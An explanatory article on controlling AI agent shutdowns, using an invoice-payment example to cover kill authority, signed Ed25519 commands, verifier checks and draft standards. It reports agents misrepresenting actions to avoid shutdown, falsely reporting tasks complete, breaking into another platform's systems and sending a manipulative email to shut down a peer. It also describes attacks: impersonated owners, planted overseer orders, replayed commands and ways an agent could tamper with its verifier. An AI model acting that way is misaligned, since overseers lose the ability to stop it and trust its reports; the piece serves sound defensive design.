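# Who may shut down an AI agent, and how signed commands prevent false shutdowns

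## Kill commands and the ways they can deceive

A kill command is a message that orders the termination of a named AI agent. An agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as reading files, sending email, running programs or moving money. Where many agents work together, a kill command may come from a person, a monitoring program or another agent. It often arrives as plain text, which anyone can write under any name. Deciding whether to shut an agent down therefore depends partly on who sent the command, whether the sender is allowed to give it, and whether what it says is true.

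The model in an agent only produces output. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the harness as the framework that retrieves data, executes tools and feeds the results back to the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a preprint, lists deciding when execution may stop as one of the harness's tasks. A model can therefore write that it has stopped while its harness keeps calling it.

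Some agentic systems also create sub-agents on their own for particular sub-tasks, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advisory guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An agent that creates, directs or reviews others is a supervisor agent, while agents without rank over one another are peers.

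A company might pay its suppliers through such a system. Invoices arrive by email. A supervisor agent passes each one to a reviewing agent, which compares it with the purchase order and the bank details on file. The invoice then goes to a payment agent, which holds the credentials for the company's bank account and sends the payment instruction. A detector, an automated monitor, watches the payments and raises an alarm when one matches a rule, for instance when a supplier's account number changed that morning. The operator is the company, represented by its head of accounts, who runs the agents and answers for them. The reviewing agent and the payment agent are peers, but they carry different risks. An opinion piece in Gulf News makes this distinction between software that checks an invoice and software with permission to pay it.

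### Four steps from decision to stop

Shutting down the payment agent requires someone to decide that it should stop, a check to authorise the command, a channel to deliver it, and a mechanism to enforce it. Any of these steps can fail while the other three work.

The decision can combine human judgment with an automatic rule. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI set up after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A monitor alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, they must pause the activity.

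Authorisation hides two questions that are easy to run together. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, repeating a software consultancy's list, separates authentication, which verifies identity, from authorisation, which determines what a sender may do. The head of accounts may prove beyond doubt who she is and still have no right to stop an agent that belongs to the legal department. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a preprint on agents that spawn other agents, writes a default rule for the second question as a formula:

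Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀)

Agent a may terminate agent b only if "kill" is among a's capabilities, κ(a), and a either created b directly (the pair is an edge, E, in the family tree of agents) or is the main agent, a₀, at the root of the tree. If the supervisor agent in the invoice system created the other two, it may stop either of them, but they may not stop each other. Explicit permissions can override this default, and so can bugs. The same preprint analyses a system in which a sub-agent could terminate its sibling.

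A kill command may enter the model's context as one more message in the conversation, or it may bypass the model and go straight to the harness or the machine underneath. Either way, it crosses channels that other parties may be able to reach. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers could alter, replay or spoof the messages between components.

Enforcing a shutdown takes more work than it may seem. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a preprint about testing AI systems, calls for checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, since any of these could continue or restart the work. A shutdown must also cover sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework, proposes recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor passes the stop signal to the agents below it, and time limits that end any agent whose supervisor is gone.

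### Asking, ending, revoking

There are three ways to stop an agent, and people often use the word "shutdown" for all of them.

The weakest kill command is a request to the model. Someone puts the request into its context and waits for it to comply, and nothing else in the system changes. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploratory study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents. One researcher pressed an agent named Ash into agreeing to leave a chat server. Ash announced over a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote, because it had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that tests how models respond to stop requests, counts a reply of TERMINATE as a stop but cautions that the reply does not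 establish that any process has ended for good.

The harness, the operating system or the cloud platform can end the process without the model's agreement, but this doesn't affect anything the program has already started. Saved instructions and shared memory may affect other agents after the run is over, and *Safe AI Evaluation* adds that the stop itself could trigger further activity. If the payment agent has already sent an instruction to the bank, killing the agent may not cancel the payment. Gulf News points out that someone has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete.

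Revocation withdraws the credentials that let the agent act, so that other systems refuse its requests. The payment agent may keep running and composing payment instructions, but the bank rejects every one. Revocation fails where a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and then relies on the cached answer, a design flaw that the Australian Signals Directorate describes in a customer-support example. Credentials that expire automatically reduce this problem, and a security specialist interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends them so that agents do not "operate in perpetuity".

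In practice, these methods are used together. Axios reports that a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The company claims that the order holds even against an agent trying to evade it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in interim advice of August 2026, wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their network access and their connection to the infrastructure that runs the model. Some of these measures allow a suspension, which people can reverse, whereas termination would lose whatever the agent was holding in working memory.

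### False stops and missed stops

A kill command can go wrong in two ways. In a false stop, an agent stops even though nobody entitled to stop it had good reason to. In a missed stop, an agent keeps running when it should have stopped.

Guarding against forged kill commands tends to increase the risk of rejecting genuine ones, and vice versa, because the receiver has only imperfect evidence about a command, such as a name, a channel or a manner of writing. A receiver that obeys whenever the evidence looks faintly credible will obey nearly every genuine command and a good many forged ones. If it demands strong evidence, it will reject the forgeries, but also a genuine order that the head of accounts types in a hurry from a borrowed phone. As long as the evidence stays the same, changing how much the receiver requires only reduces one error by increasing the other. The same tradeoff applies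 to an alarm threshold on a detector and to a rule that a second person must approve each stop.

Biyani and colleagues measured how often seven models ignored direct stop requests and how often they obeyed false ones. The models had no way to check where a request came from. For the first test, they inserted stop requests into recorded sessions from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. For the second, they hid an order from a supposed "human overseer" in files and query results that the agent read during its task, 32 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of the direct requests, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the planted orders but failed to comply with 47.5% of the direct requests. Fable 5 stopped for one planted order and failed to comply with 23.0% of the direct requests.

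One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did reasonably well on both counts (6.7%, and 5 of 32), so the trade-off is only a tendency. Thirty-two trials is also a small sample, and the planted order used only one of the six wordings from the direct test, the one that models obeyed most readily there too. The figures are therefore a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size. Better evidence about the sender could in principle reduce both errors at once. A digital signature, a value that the receiver can check against the sender's public key, is meant to provide that evidence.

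Switching off the payment agent when in doubt is a mostly reasonable policy, since a false stop usually means only that suppliers get their money a day late. But an attacker who can stop the agent at will can hold up the company's payments on the last day of the quarter without any access to the bank. Shutting down a model could also disrupt critical services that rely on it, according to IT Brew.

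A false stop command is dangerous when it targets the agent that reviews payments. If the system lets payments through when no review comes back, an attacker can easily get a fraudulent invoice paid by stopping the reviewer. The paying agent, which should have been stopped instead, then pays the invoice.

An attacker may also use a false kill command to put a malicious agent in the stopped agent's place. Where a service has to keep running, *Safe AI Evaluation* requires a trusted replacement to take over before the old agent stops. This safeguard works only if the replacement can in fact be trusted. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious agents under legitimate-looking names. If a false command removes a payment agent and the supervisor agent picks one of these malicious agents to replace it, the malicious agent receives both the task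 and the bank credentials.

### Four kinds of deception

A shutdown assertion is a claim that a certain person orders a shutdown, that there is a reason for one, or that one has already happened. There are four kinds of deceptive shutdown assertions, and they need different defences.

The simplest deceptive kill command is one forged in another person's name. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID did not match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the impostor as its owner. According to the paper's summary, Ash complied with an order to shut down, but according to a screenshot caption, it only began to prepare for a shutdown. The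 impostor also got Ash to delete its own memory and configuration files. In the invoice system, an attacker could send an invoice whose small print contains an order from "the head of accounts" to halt, which the reviewing agent would read because its job is to read invoices.

A sender may also be who they claim to be but lie about the reason for the command. Another researcher in the same study persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" kept in a document the researcher could edit, and later added a holiday on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash then sent a manipulative email to an agent named Flux. The study describes this only as an attempt, but the email did come from Ash, so it would have passed a check on its origin. Suppose an attacker takes over the supervisor agent in the invoice system and uses it to tell the harness that the reviewing agent is leaking supplier data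 and must stop at once. The supervisor is entitled to give that order, but there is no leak. An honest supervisor that mistakenly believed there was a leak would cause the same false stop.

In the third kind, every word of the command is genuine, but it arrives at the wrong time or at the wrong agent. Replay means sending an old command again to repeat its effect, and redirection means sending a command to an agent it wasn't meant for. For example, the head of accounts stops the payment agent in March, during a fault at the bank, and an attacker who kept a copy of the command sends it again in June. Or she orders "stop now" without naming an agent, and the attacker sends the message to the reviewing agent. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate lists replay among the risks to messages between agents and recommends checking each message's integrity and freshness, but it cites no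 case of a replayed kill command.

The last kind is a false report that an agent has already stopped. Unlike the other three, it leads directly to a missed stop. The payment agent answers "terminated", the head of accounts moves on, and a scheduled job pays forty invoices at midnight. The report may come from the agent itself or from anyone who can write to the status page. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. A false report can also be unintentional. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues document, agents reported a task complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Gulf News gives the example of a quiet dashboard, behind which connected services may still be working through earlier instructions. The defence is to check the processes, pending tasks and credentials directly, in records that the agents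 cannot modify.

### Five candidates for kill authority

Kill authority is the recognised right to have a kill command carried out against a given agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to settle before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong. The kill-switch bills that members of the US Congress introduced in 2026 concern the ability to halt the most powerful systems. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI that comes inside purchased software. In a system of several agents, more parties could hold kill authority. For the payment agent, the candidates are the human operator, the detector, the supervisor agent, its peers (the reviewing agent and any others that might vote on a shutdown), and the payment agent itself.

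## How a signed kill command is made and checked

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a particular private key. In the invoice system, the head of accounts uses software to generate two matching keys. She keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Her software signs a kill command with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. The text matters as much as the signature, because an attacker who obtains a validly signed message that says only "stop now" can choose which agent to stop and when.

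### Keys, signatures and the checking equation

A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a private key and a public key. Signing takes the private key and a message and outputs a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and outputs yes or no. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a research design for governing AI agents, defines these procedures and builds on them.

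Ed25519 is one such scheme. RFC 8032, *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017), specifies it. The RFC is an informational document that records the consensus of a cryptography research group, not an internet standard. An Ed25519 private key is 32 random bytes, the public key is 32 bytes, and a signature is 64 bytes however long the message is.

The scheme uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Everyone uses the same public point on the curve, called B, and [n]B means the sum of n copies of B. A computer can calculate [n]B from n almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover n from [n]B when n is very large.

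To make a key pair, the software feeds the private key into SHA-512, a hash function that turns any input into 64 random-looking bytes. Half of the output, with a few bits fixed, becomes a secret number s. The other half becomes a secret prefix. The public key is the point A = [s]B. To sign a message M, the software then computes four values in turn:

r = H(prefix, M)
R = [r]B
k = H(R, A, M)
S = r + k·s

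H is SHA-512 with its output read as a number, and the sum in the last line wraps around at a fixed prime of about 2²⁵². The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier has the message, the public key and the signature, so it can compute k for itself. It then checks one equation:

[S]B = R + [k]A

In words, adding B to itself S times must lead to the same point as adding k copies of the public key to R. For a genuine signature it always does, because S is r + k·s, and so [S]B equals [r]B plus k copies of [s]B, which is R + [k]A. (Josefsson and Liusvaara's full version multiplies both sides by 8, but they accept the simpler check.)

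If an attacker changes one letter of the message, k changes and the two sides of the equation no longer match. He also can't easily sign a message of his own. He has to choose R before he knows k, because k is computed partly from R. Then he needs an S that satisfies the equation, and finding one without s means working back from a point on the curve to a number. If k didn't depend on R, he could pick any S and calculate a matching R.

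The secret r needs protection as well. If a sender used the same r for two different commands, an attacker could subtract one S from the other and solve for s. Ed25519 avoids this by computing r from the prefix and the message, so it doesn't need a fresh random number for each signature.

Syros and colleagues assume that their signatures are "unforgeable" in the exact sense cryptographers use. This means that an attacker who can get the key's owner to sign any number of messages of the attacker's choice still can't produce a valid signature on a message the owner hasn't signed. The definition doesn't cover copies, so resending an old kill command with its old signature doesn't count as forgery.

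The definition also assumes that the private key stays secret and that the attacker has limited computing power. Josefsson and Liusvaara put the strength of Ed25519 at around 128 bits, so an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations. They add that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break it.

### Why a shared secret fails

A message authentication code is a simpler tool that uses one secret key both to create and to check a short tag. The sender computes the tag from the key and the message. The receiver recomputes it from the received message and compares the two tags.

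A shared key works between two parties who trust each other. In the invoice system, the head of accounts, the supervisor agent, the reviewing agent and the payment agent would all need the same key, because each of them has to check commands. The reviewing agent, or anyone who took it over with a malicious invoice, could then compute a correct tag for a forged order from the head of accounts to stop the payment agent. Public-key signatures prevent this because the key used to check a command can't be used to sign one.

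A separate secret for each pair of sender and receiver would fix this, but five senders and forty agents would need 200 secrets, while signatures would need only five key pairs. A single secret shared between the head of accounts and one well-protected verifier is a more reasonable design, since the verifier decides what stops anyway. But if people later dispute who gave an order, the tag in the log can't prove who did, because both the head of accounts and whoever runs the verifier could have produced it.

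AWS's undated guidance, *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, tells developers to sign messages between agents and to verify them before acting on them. According to the guidance, encrypting the network connection is not enough because that protection ends once a message is in a queue. It also advises against using one encryption key for all agents, since a leak would then affect every message.

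AWS recommends separate signing keys for each trust zone, a group of agents that the operator trusts to the same degree. This is too coarse for kill commands, because if several agents in a zone share a key, a valid signature shows only which zone the order came from, not which agent sent it. The head of accounts and her deputy therefore each need their own key.

### What the signed text has to contain

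Suppose the head of accounts wants to suspend the payment agent at 09:14 because a supplier's bank details look wrong. Her command needs every field in the table, because each one prevents a particular attack.

| Field | Example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Head of accounts, key 3 | Pass the command off as the order of someone with more authority |
| Target agent | Payment agent | Send the command to the reviewing agent |
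| Run | Run 4417 | Use the command against the same agent after a restart |
| Action | Suspend | Turn a suspension into a termination |
| Scope | This agent and its sub-agents | Widen the stop to other agents, or let the sub-agents carry on |
| Reason | Supplier's bank details changed today | Attach a false justification to a genuine order |
| Issue time | 09:14 | Deliver an old "suspend" after a newer "resume" |
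| Expiry | 09:19 | Hold the command back and deliver it hours later |
| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | Send a second copy before the command expires |

Some of these fields come from designs for permission tokens, the digital passes that let one agent use another or act on an account. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a single-author draft specification, treats a token without an expiry as invalid and gives each token a 128-bit nonce, a random number used only once. A SAGA token contains a nonce, an issue time, an expiry time and the key of the agent that may use it. Neither design defines a kill command with all the fields above, but tokens and kill commands face the same attacks.

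The verifier keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and rejects any command that reuses one. If commands expire after five minutes, the verifier can delete each nonce after five minutes, plus an allowance for clocks that disagree. Without an expiry, it would have to keep the whole list forever. The list has to survive a restart, or an attacker could crash the verifier and then replay a recent command.

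Setting the expiry time involves the same trade-off between false stops and missed stops. An expiry of an hour gives an attacker time to hold back an order and release it at a bad moment, but with ten seconds the verifier may reject a genuine order because the network was slow or its own clock ran ahead. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a preprint on checking agent actions at runtime, bounds the chance of a successful forgery using one term for the signature scheme and separate terms for deployment failures, including one for clocks.

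A challenge relies only on the receiver's clock, which avoids comparing two clocks. In Fernandez's protocol, the receiver sends the requester a random number that can be used only once, within 30 seconds, and the requester signs it together with the request. The drawback for a kill command is that the requester must first reach the receiver and get an answer, which may not be possible if the emergency affects the network.

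A signature check works only if the verifier checks the same bytes the sender signed, but the same command can be written as many different byte sequences. JSON, a common format for structured messages, allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them. If a program between the head of accounts and the verifier reorders the fields, the command means the same thing but the signature no longer matches. The verifier then rejects a genuine command, and the payment agent keeps running.

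Ambiguous text is more dangerous because it can cause a false stop. For example, a command might name two targets under the same field name, first the payment agent and then the reviewing agent. One program may read the first target and another the second. The verifier could then check the sender's authority over the payment agent while the harness stops the reviewing agent, which is the wrong one, even though the signature is valid. Repeated fields are therefore a reason to reject a command, and the harness should act on the same parsed command that the verifier checked.

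The remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that leaves only one way to write a given command. Fernandez uses RFC 8785, a published scheme for JSON, then hashes the result with SHA-256 and signs the hash with Ed25519. The extra hash slightly weakens security. Ed25519 stays secure even if someone finds two inputs with the same hash, but according to Josefsson and Liusvaara, this holds only when it signs the message itself. If it signs a SHA-256 hash instead, two commands with the same hash would share a signature.

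### The verifier's checks, in order

The verifier is the component that decides whether a kill command goes ahead. For the command above, it could proceed like this:

1. It reads the sender's name and looks up the public key in its own registry. It ignores any key that the message itself supplies.
2. It puts the text into canonical form and checks the signature. If the check fails, it discards the message.
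3. It checks that the company has not withdrawn the key.
4. It checks that the target and the run match the agent it is about to stop.
5. It compares the issue time and the expiry with its own clock.
6. It looks for the nonce in its list and, if the nonce is new, adds it in the same operation, so that two copies arriving together cannot both pass.
7. It looks up whether this sender may take this action against this agent, with this scope.
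8. It passes the order to the harness or the platform, records the outcome and sends the sender a signed acknowledgement.

The verifier checks the signature early for two reasons. Fernandez's specification forbids processing the content of any object whose signature is invalid, which keeps hostile text away from the rest of the software. Checking signatures before recording nonces also stops an attacker from blocking a genuine command. Otherwise, the attacker could copy the command's nonce and send it ahead in an unsigned message, and the verifier would reject the genuine command as a replay.

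Steps 1 to 6 establish that the command is genuine, current and meant for this agent. Step 7 separately checks whether the sender is authorised to give the command, using a list of permissions that the operator maintains. When the head of accounts moves to another department, the company can remove her right to stop the payment agent without changing her key.

In SAGA, users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and can deactivate their own agents at any time but never anyone else's. A company would probably need finer rules, such as one that lets a deputy suspend a payment agent but not terminate it.

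An agent may not stop as soon as a kill command is approved. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which the system records a shutdown in a central ledger in one step, but an action it authorised earlier can still take effect until each connected service has put up its own barrier. The acknowledgement in step 8 should therefore report which services have confirmed the stop.

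### Six messages about the payment agent

At 09:14 the head of accounts sends the command from the table. The signature matches, the fields are valid, and the permissions list allows her to suspend the payment agent, so the verifier suspends it. She checks the invoice, confirms that the supplier has changed banks, and sends a signed "resume" at 09:16.

An attacker who intercepts her command might change the target from the payment agent to the reviewing agent. The altered text gives a different k, so the equation fails and the verifier discards the message. This protects the reviewing agent, but the payment agent is still running because the original order hasn't arrived. Since a signature doesn't guarantee delivery, the head of accounts should treat a missing acknowledgement as a sign that her order didn't arrive.

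The attacker might instead copy the original command and send it again at 09:17, a minute after she resumed the agent. The signature is valid and the command won't expire for another two minutes, but the verifier refuses the copy because the nonce is already on its list.

He might also deliver an unaltered copy to the part of the system that controls the reviewing agent. The signature is still valid, but the verifier follows the signed text, which names the payment agent, and ignores the delivery address. The run number likewise limits a command to one run, so a restart can also block a genuine order. If the payment agent crashes at 09:14 and comes back as run 4418, a command for run 4417 no longer applies. An operator who wants to stop the agent regardless of its run number has to specify that in the command's scope.

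An attacker could also block the original command and release it at 11:00, just before the company's main payment run. The verifier has never seen this nonce, so checking the list would not catch the replay. It still rejects the command, which expired at 09:19, and the payment run goes ahead.

The last message comes from the reviewing agent, which signs an order to terminate the payment agent with its own key. The signature is valid, the target is correct, and the nonce is fresh, but the verifier rejects the order because the permissions list doesn't allow the reviewing agent to stop its peer. The verifier should log the attempt as a valid signature without authority because, unlike a random forgery, it means that either the permissions list is out of date or the reviewing agent is misbehaving.

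Syros and colleagues ran a comparable test on SAGA's permission tokens, using eight attacking agents. The protocol blocked seven, including agents that presented an expired or used-up token, another agent's token, or another agent's registration signature. The eighth had a valid token and was accepted, limited only by the token's expiry and request limit. Checking a token took the receiving agent about a quarter of a millisecond, so such checks are unlikely to delay an emergency stop noticeably.

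### Keeping the verifier and the keys away from the agents

These checks offer little protection if an agent can tamper with the program that runs them. If the payment agent can run commands on the verifier's machine, it could lock out the head of accounts by replacing her public key with one of its own. It could also set the clock forward so that every kill command looks expired, or swap the verifier for a script that always returns "invalid". None of this requires the private key. The public key need not be secret, but only the operator should be able to change the verifier's copy.

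The verifier should run on infrastructure separate from the agent's, with its own registry, clock and nonce list, and send its verdict straight to the harness. If the verdict reaches the model as text, an attacker can fake it by writing "signature verified" in an invoice. In the ShutdownMod experiments, the model itself decides how to answer a stop request, but Biyani and colleagues still had an outside controller check the signature and put no key file or verifier in the agent's environment.

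Even a verifier kept apart from the agents can be compromised by someone else. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised SAGA Provider can drop a user's request to revoke an agent and report that it succeeded. The paper suggests testing the Provider with dummy agents, which a user registers, revokes and then tries to contact. This works only if the Provider cannot tell the test from a real request.

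The private key needs to be kept even further from the agents. An agent that runs on the head of accounts' laptop to prepare reports may be able to read every file there, including a key file. Companies can keep such keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who can send requests to the device can still get signatures. AWS, whose key-management service also signs on request, recommends an alarm for any signing operation by an agent that should only verify signatures.

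Anyone who steals the key, or can use it at will, can sign commands that are mathematically identical to the owner's. The thief can stop every agent that the head of accounts may stop, and steps 1 to 7 will not catch it until the company withdraws the key. After that, the verifier has to reject everything the key has signed, including orders that the owner signed before the theft and that are still on their way. It cannot use the dates in the messages to separate genuine commands from false ones, because the thief can write any issue time.

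Under Fernandez's specification, the old and new keys can overlap for up to seven days in a routine replacement. After a compromise there is no overlap, and everything signed with the old key becomes invalid at once. If the head of accounts' compromised key was the only one with authority over the payment agent, nobody can send the agent a valid kill command until a new key is in the registry. The company should therefore have a second authorised key ready, kept in a different place and preferably by a different person. Requiring more than one signature would also limit what a single stolen key can do.

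### A kill endpoint in a draft certificate profile

An X.509 certificate is a file that links a public key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, signs the file to confirm that the key belongs to that name. Websites have relied on these certificates for decades. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents that can include the web address of a kill switch.

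The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, published it on 31 July 2026 as a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires in January 2027. Its first page lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is Sharif's aim and doesn't mean the IETF has adopted it.

Under the draft, whoever wants to stop an agent must send a signed request, including the serial number of the agent's certificate, to the address in that certificate. The platform that runs the agent must then halt all the agent's operations at once, mark it as revoked in its own records and log who sent the request, when and why. It should also tell the certificate authority. If the endpoint is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. Nobody may reactivate a killed agent under the same certificate, so resuming its work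 requires a new one.

The certificate's serial number serves as the target field. It guards against redirection, provided the platform also checks which authority issued the certificate, since two authorities can use the same number. The draft omits most of the other fields, and prescribes no nonce, expiry or list of people who may send a kill request. It requires a reason in the log but not in the request. A platform that followed the draft exactly could check the signature, but would still need its own rules for whose signatures to accept.

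The missing nonce is less of a problem for a kill than for a suspension, because a kill is irreversible. If an attacker copies the kill request and sends it again a month later, the old agent is already dead, and the copy doesn't apply to its replacement, which has a new certificate with a new serial number. But a copied suspension command would stop the payment agent again after the head of accounts had resumed it. A copied "resume" could be worse, since it would restart an agent that she had stopped for good reason.

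The missing expiry is a more serious gap. An attacker could intercept a kill request before it reaches the endpoint. The head of accounts, seeing no effect, might fix the problem another way and forget about the request. It would stay usable while the agent's certificate is valid, which under the draft's recommendations can be up to a year for a long-running agent. The attacker could then deliver it on the last day of the quarter, shutting down the payment agent until the company obtained a new certificate. A nonce would not catch this either, because the request would not have been delivered before.

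Making kills irreversible thus removes one attack but makes every false stop that gets through more harmful. For the payment agent, a reversible suspension with a nonce and a short expiry seems the better first response. Termination would be a separate order, issued after somebody has looked at the evidence.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a certain key signed a certain text, but the link from the key to a person is an assumption. Also, if malware controls the head of accounts' laptop, the screen may show "suspend the payment agent" while the device signs "terminate the reviewing agent". A signing device with its own display makes this harder. Sharif's draft describes hardware that requires a person to act physically, but only as an option for agents with the highest level of authority.

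A signature also can't show whether the sender has been deceived. In *SAGA*, the slides for a conference talk on their system, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report that they checked the protocol with two automated proof tools, Verifpal and ProVerif. They assumed an adversary who can intercept and fabricate any message but can't break the cryptography. They proved that agent registration and communication between agents are authentic, and that the communication stays secret. But they say the design doesn't attempt to defend against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads hijacks its behaviour.

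This is a large exception for kill commands. If a malicious invoice tricks the supervisor agent into believing there is a data leak, the supervisor uses its own key to sign an order to stop the reviewing agent. The supervisor has the authority to give that order, so the command passes every check. Similarly, a signature on a false report that an agent has stopped proves only where the report came from.

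A signature makes it riskier to give a false reason for a shutdown, because it leaves evidence that the sender cannot easily disown unless she can plausibly claim that someone stole her key. This may deter an employee with a grudge, but it will not deter an attacker who has taken over an agent or prevent an honest mistake, such as a misread alert.

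## The case for human operators alone

The main reason to reserve kill authority for human operators is that an attacker who uses a malicious invoice to take over the supervisor agent then gains no power to shut anything down. The hijacked supervisor can sign a valid order to stop the reviewing agent only if the company has put the supervisor's key on the permissions list. If the list holds only people's keys, the verifier rejects the order at step 7, even if the story about a data leak is convincing.

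Human operators also need fewer keys, and their keys are easier to guard. Suppose the company runs forty agents and three people may stop them. Each person can keep a key on a hardware device in a locked drawer, and an auditor can read the whole permissions list in a minute. If supervisor agents could also stop other agents, the list would change whenever a supervisor was started or retired, and each new key would be stored on a server whose software reads untrusted text.

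A person who orders a shutdown can also be held accountable. When a false stop holds up the quarter's payments, the company can ask the head of accounts what she saw and why she acted, and it can discipline her. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how legal systems halt dangerous technologies, the law professor Oren Perez describes how Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Courts punished people for it with sentences of 40 and 84 months. This argument is limited because an operator answers for its agents whether or not a person gave the order, but a human decision adds a named individual who looked at the evidence at the time.

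All of this helps prevent false stops. The position is weak on missed stops, because every shutdown has to wait for a person.

### How products and draft standards build it

Okta, which sells identity and access management, offers a kill switch for AI agents that only an administrator can trigger. The administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorisation server that issues its tokens. After that the agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. If the payment agent had a token with fifty minutes left when the administrator finished all three steps, it could keep making payments for those fifty minutes. Okta plans to add automated triggers, so the current manual switch doesn't reflect a belief that only people should control it.

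The security company CrowdStrike sells a switch that, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, lets a security team terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut its access to the company network. Okta's switch does less, because it leaves the process running. Both descriptions come from the vendors, so they are evidence of how the switches were designed, but only independent tests could show how well they work.

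AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026) is an early draft, version 0.1, of one chapter in a proposed identity standard for agents. It treats a kill as a "governed action", meaning the system checks the sender's authority under the same kind of policy that it applies to the agents' own actions. The system must refuse and log any attempt by someone without that authority, and record who authorised each kill and why. An order can target one agent, one session, or every agent that acts for a given person or organisation. A single order could therefore stop every agent working for the head of accounts. Because of this reach, the draft treats the kill switch as a target for attackers and advises operators to require confirmation from someone senior.

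In the draft's worked example, a monitoring system detects that injected instructions have taken over a forensics agent, which is trying to smuggle out data. The head of the security team orders the agent shut down. The sample order includes the target, authoriser, reason and time, but no nonce or expiry, the same gap as in Sharif's draft.

Neither draft limits shutdown authority to people. The AEGIS chapter refers to "authorized principals", and Sharif requires the signature of the "invoking principal" and defines a principal as a human user, an organisation or another agent. A company that wants only people to have shutdown authority has to write that rule into its own permissions list.

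Even then, the list contains keys, which software on a person's computer may be able to use. Sharif's optional hardware device reduces this risk. It holds a key that nobody can extract, signs a receipt for each approval or denial, and has a physical control for halting the agent. An agent that had taken over the head of accounts' laptop could ask for her approval but couldn't press the button. Only the draft's highest trust level, which covers large payments, includes this option. Ordinary payments belong to the level below, so an agent that only pays routine invoices would not qualify, though a company could still buy such devices.

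### The user, the developer or the government

"Human operators" could mean three groups of people, each with a different way to shut down an agent. The company that runs the payment agent can stop that agent. The developer of the underlying model can cut off the model, which disables the agents of every customer that relies on it. A government usually has to order one of the other two to act.

The company using the agent knows the most about the case. Its head of accounts can phone the supplier and ask whether it has changed banks, while the model's developer sees at most a stream of requests. European law partly follows this reasoning. Perez explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control for their human overseers. The Act obliges the organisation using such a system to suspend it when there is reason to think it dangerous, but gives no public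 authority the power to press the button.

But many companies may not be ready to use that power. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in this problem, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

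Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, says his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, and would let the company, not the federal government, decide when to use it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. Senator Rand Paul objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

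A developer is well placed to stop a model that misbehaves everywhere at once, but loses revenue by doing so. Perez also compared the published safety frameworks of leading developers and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

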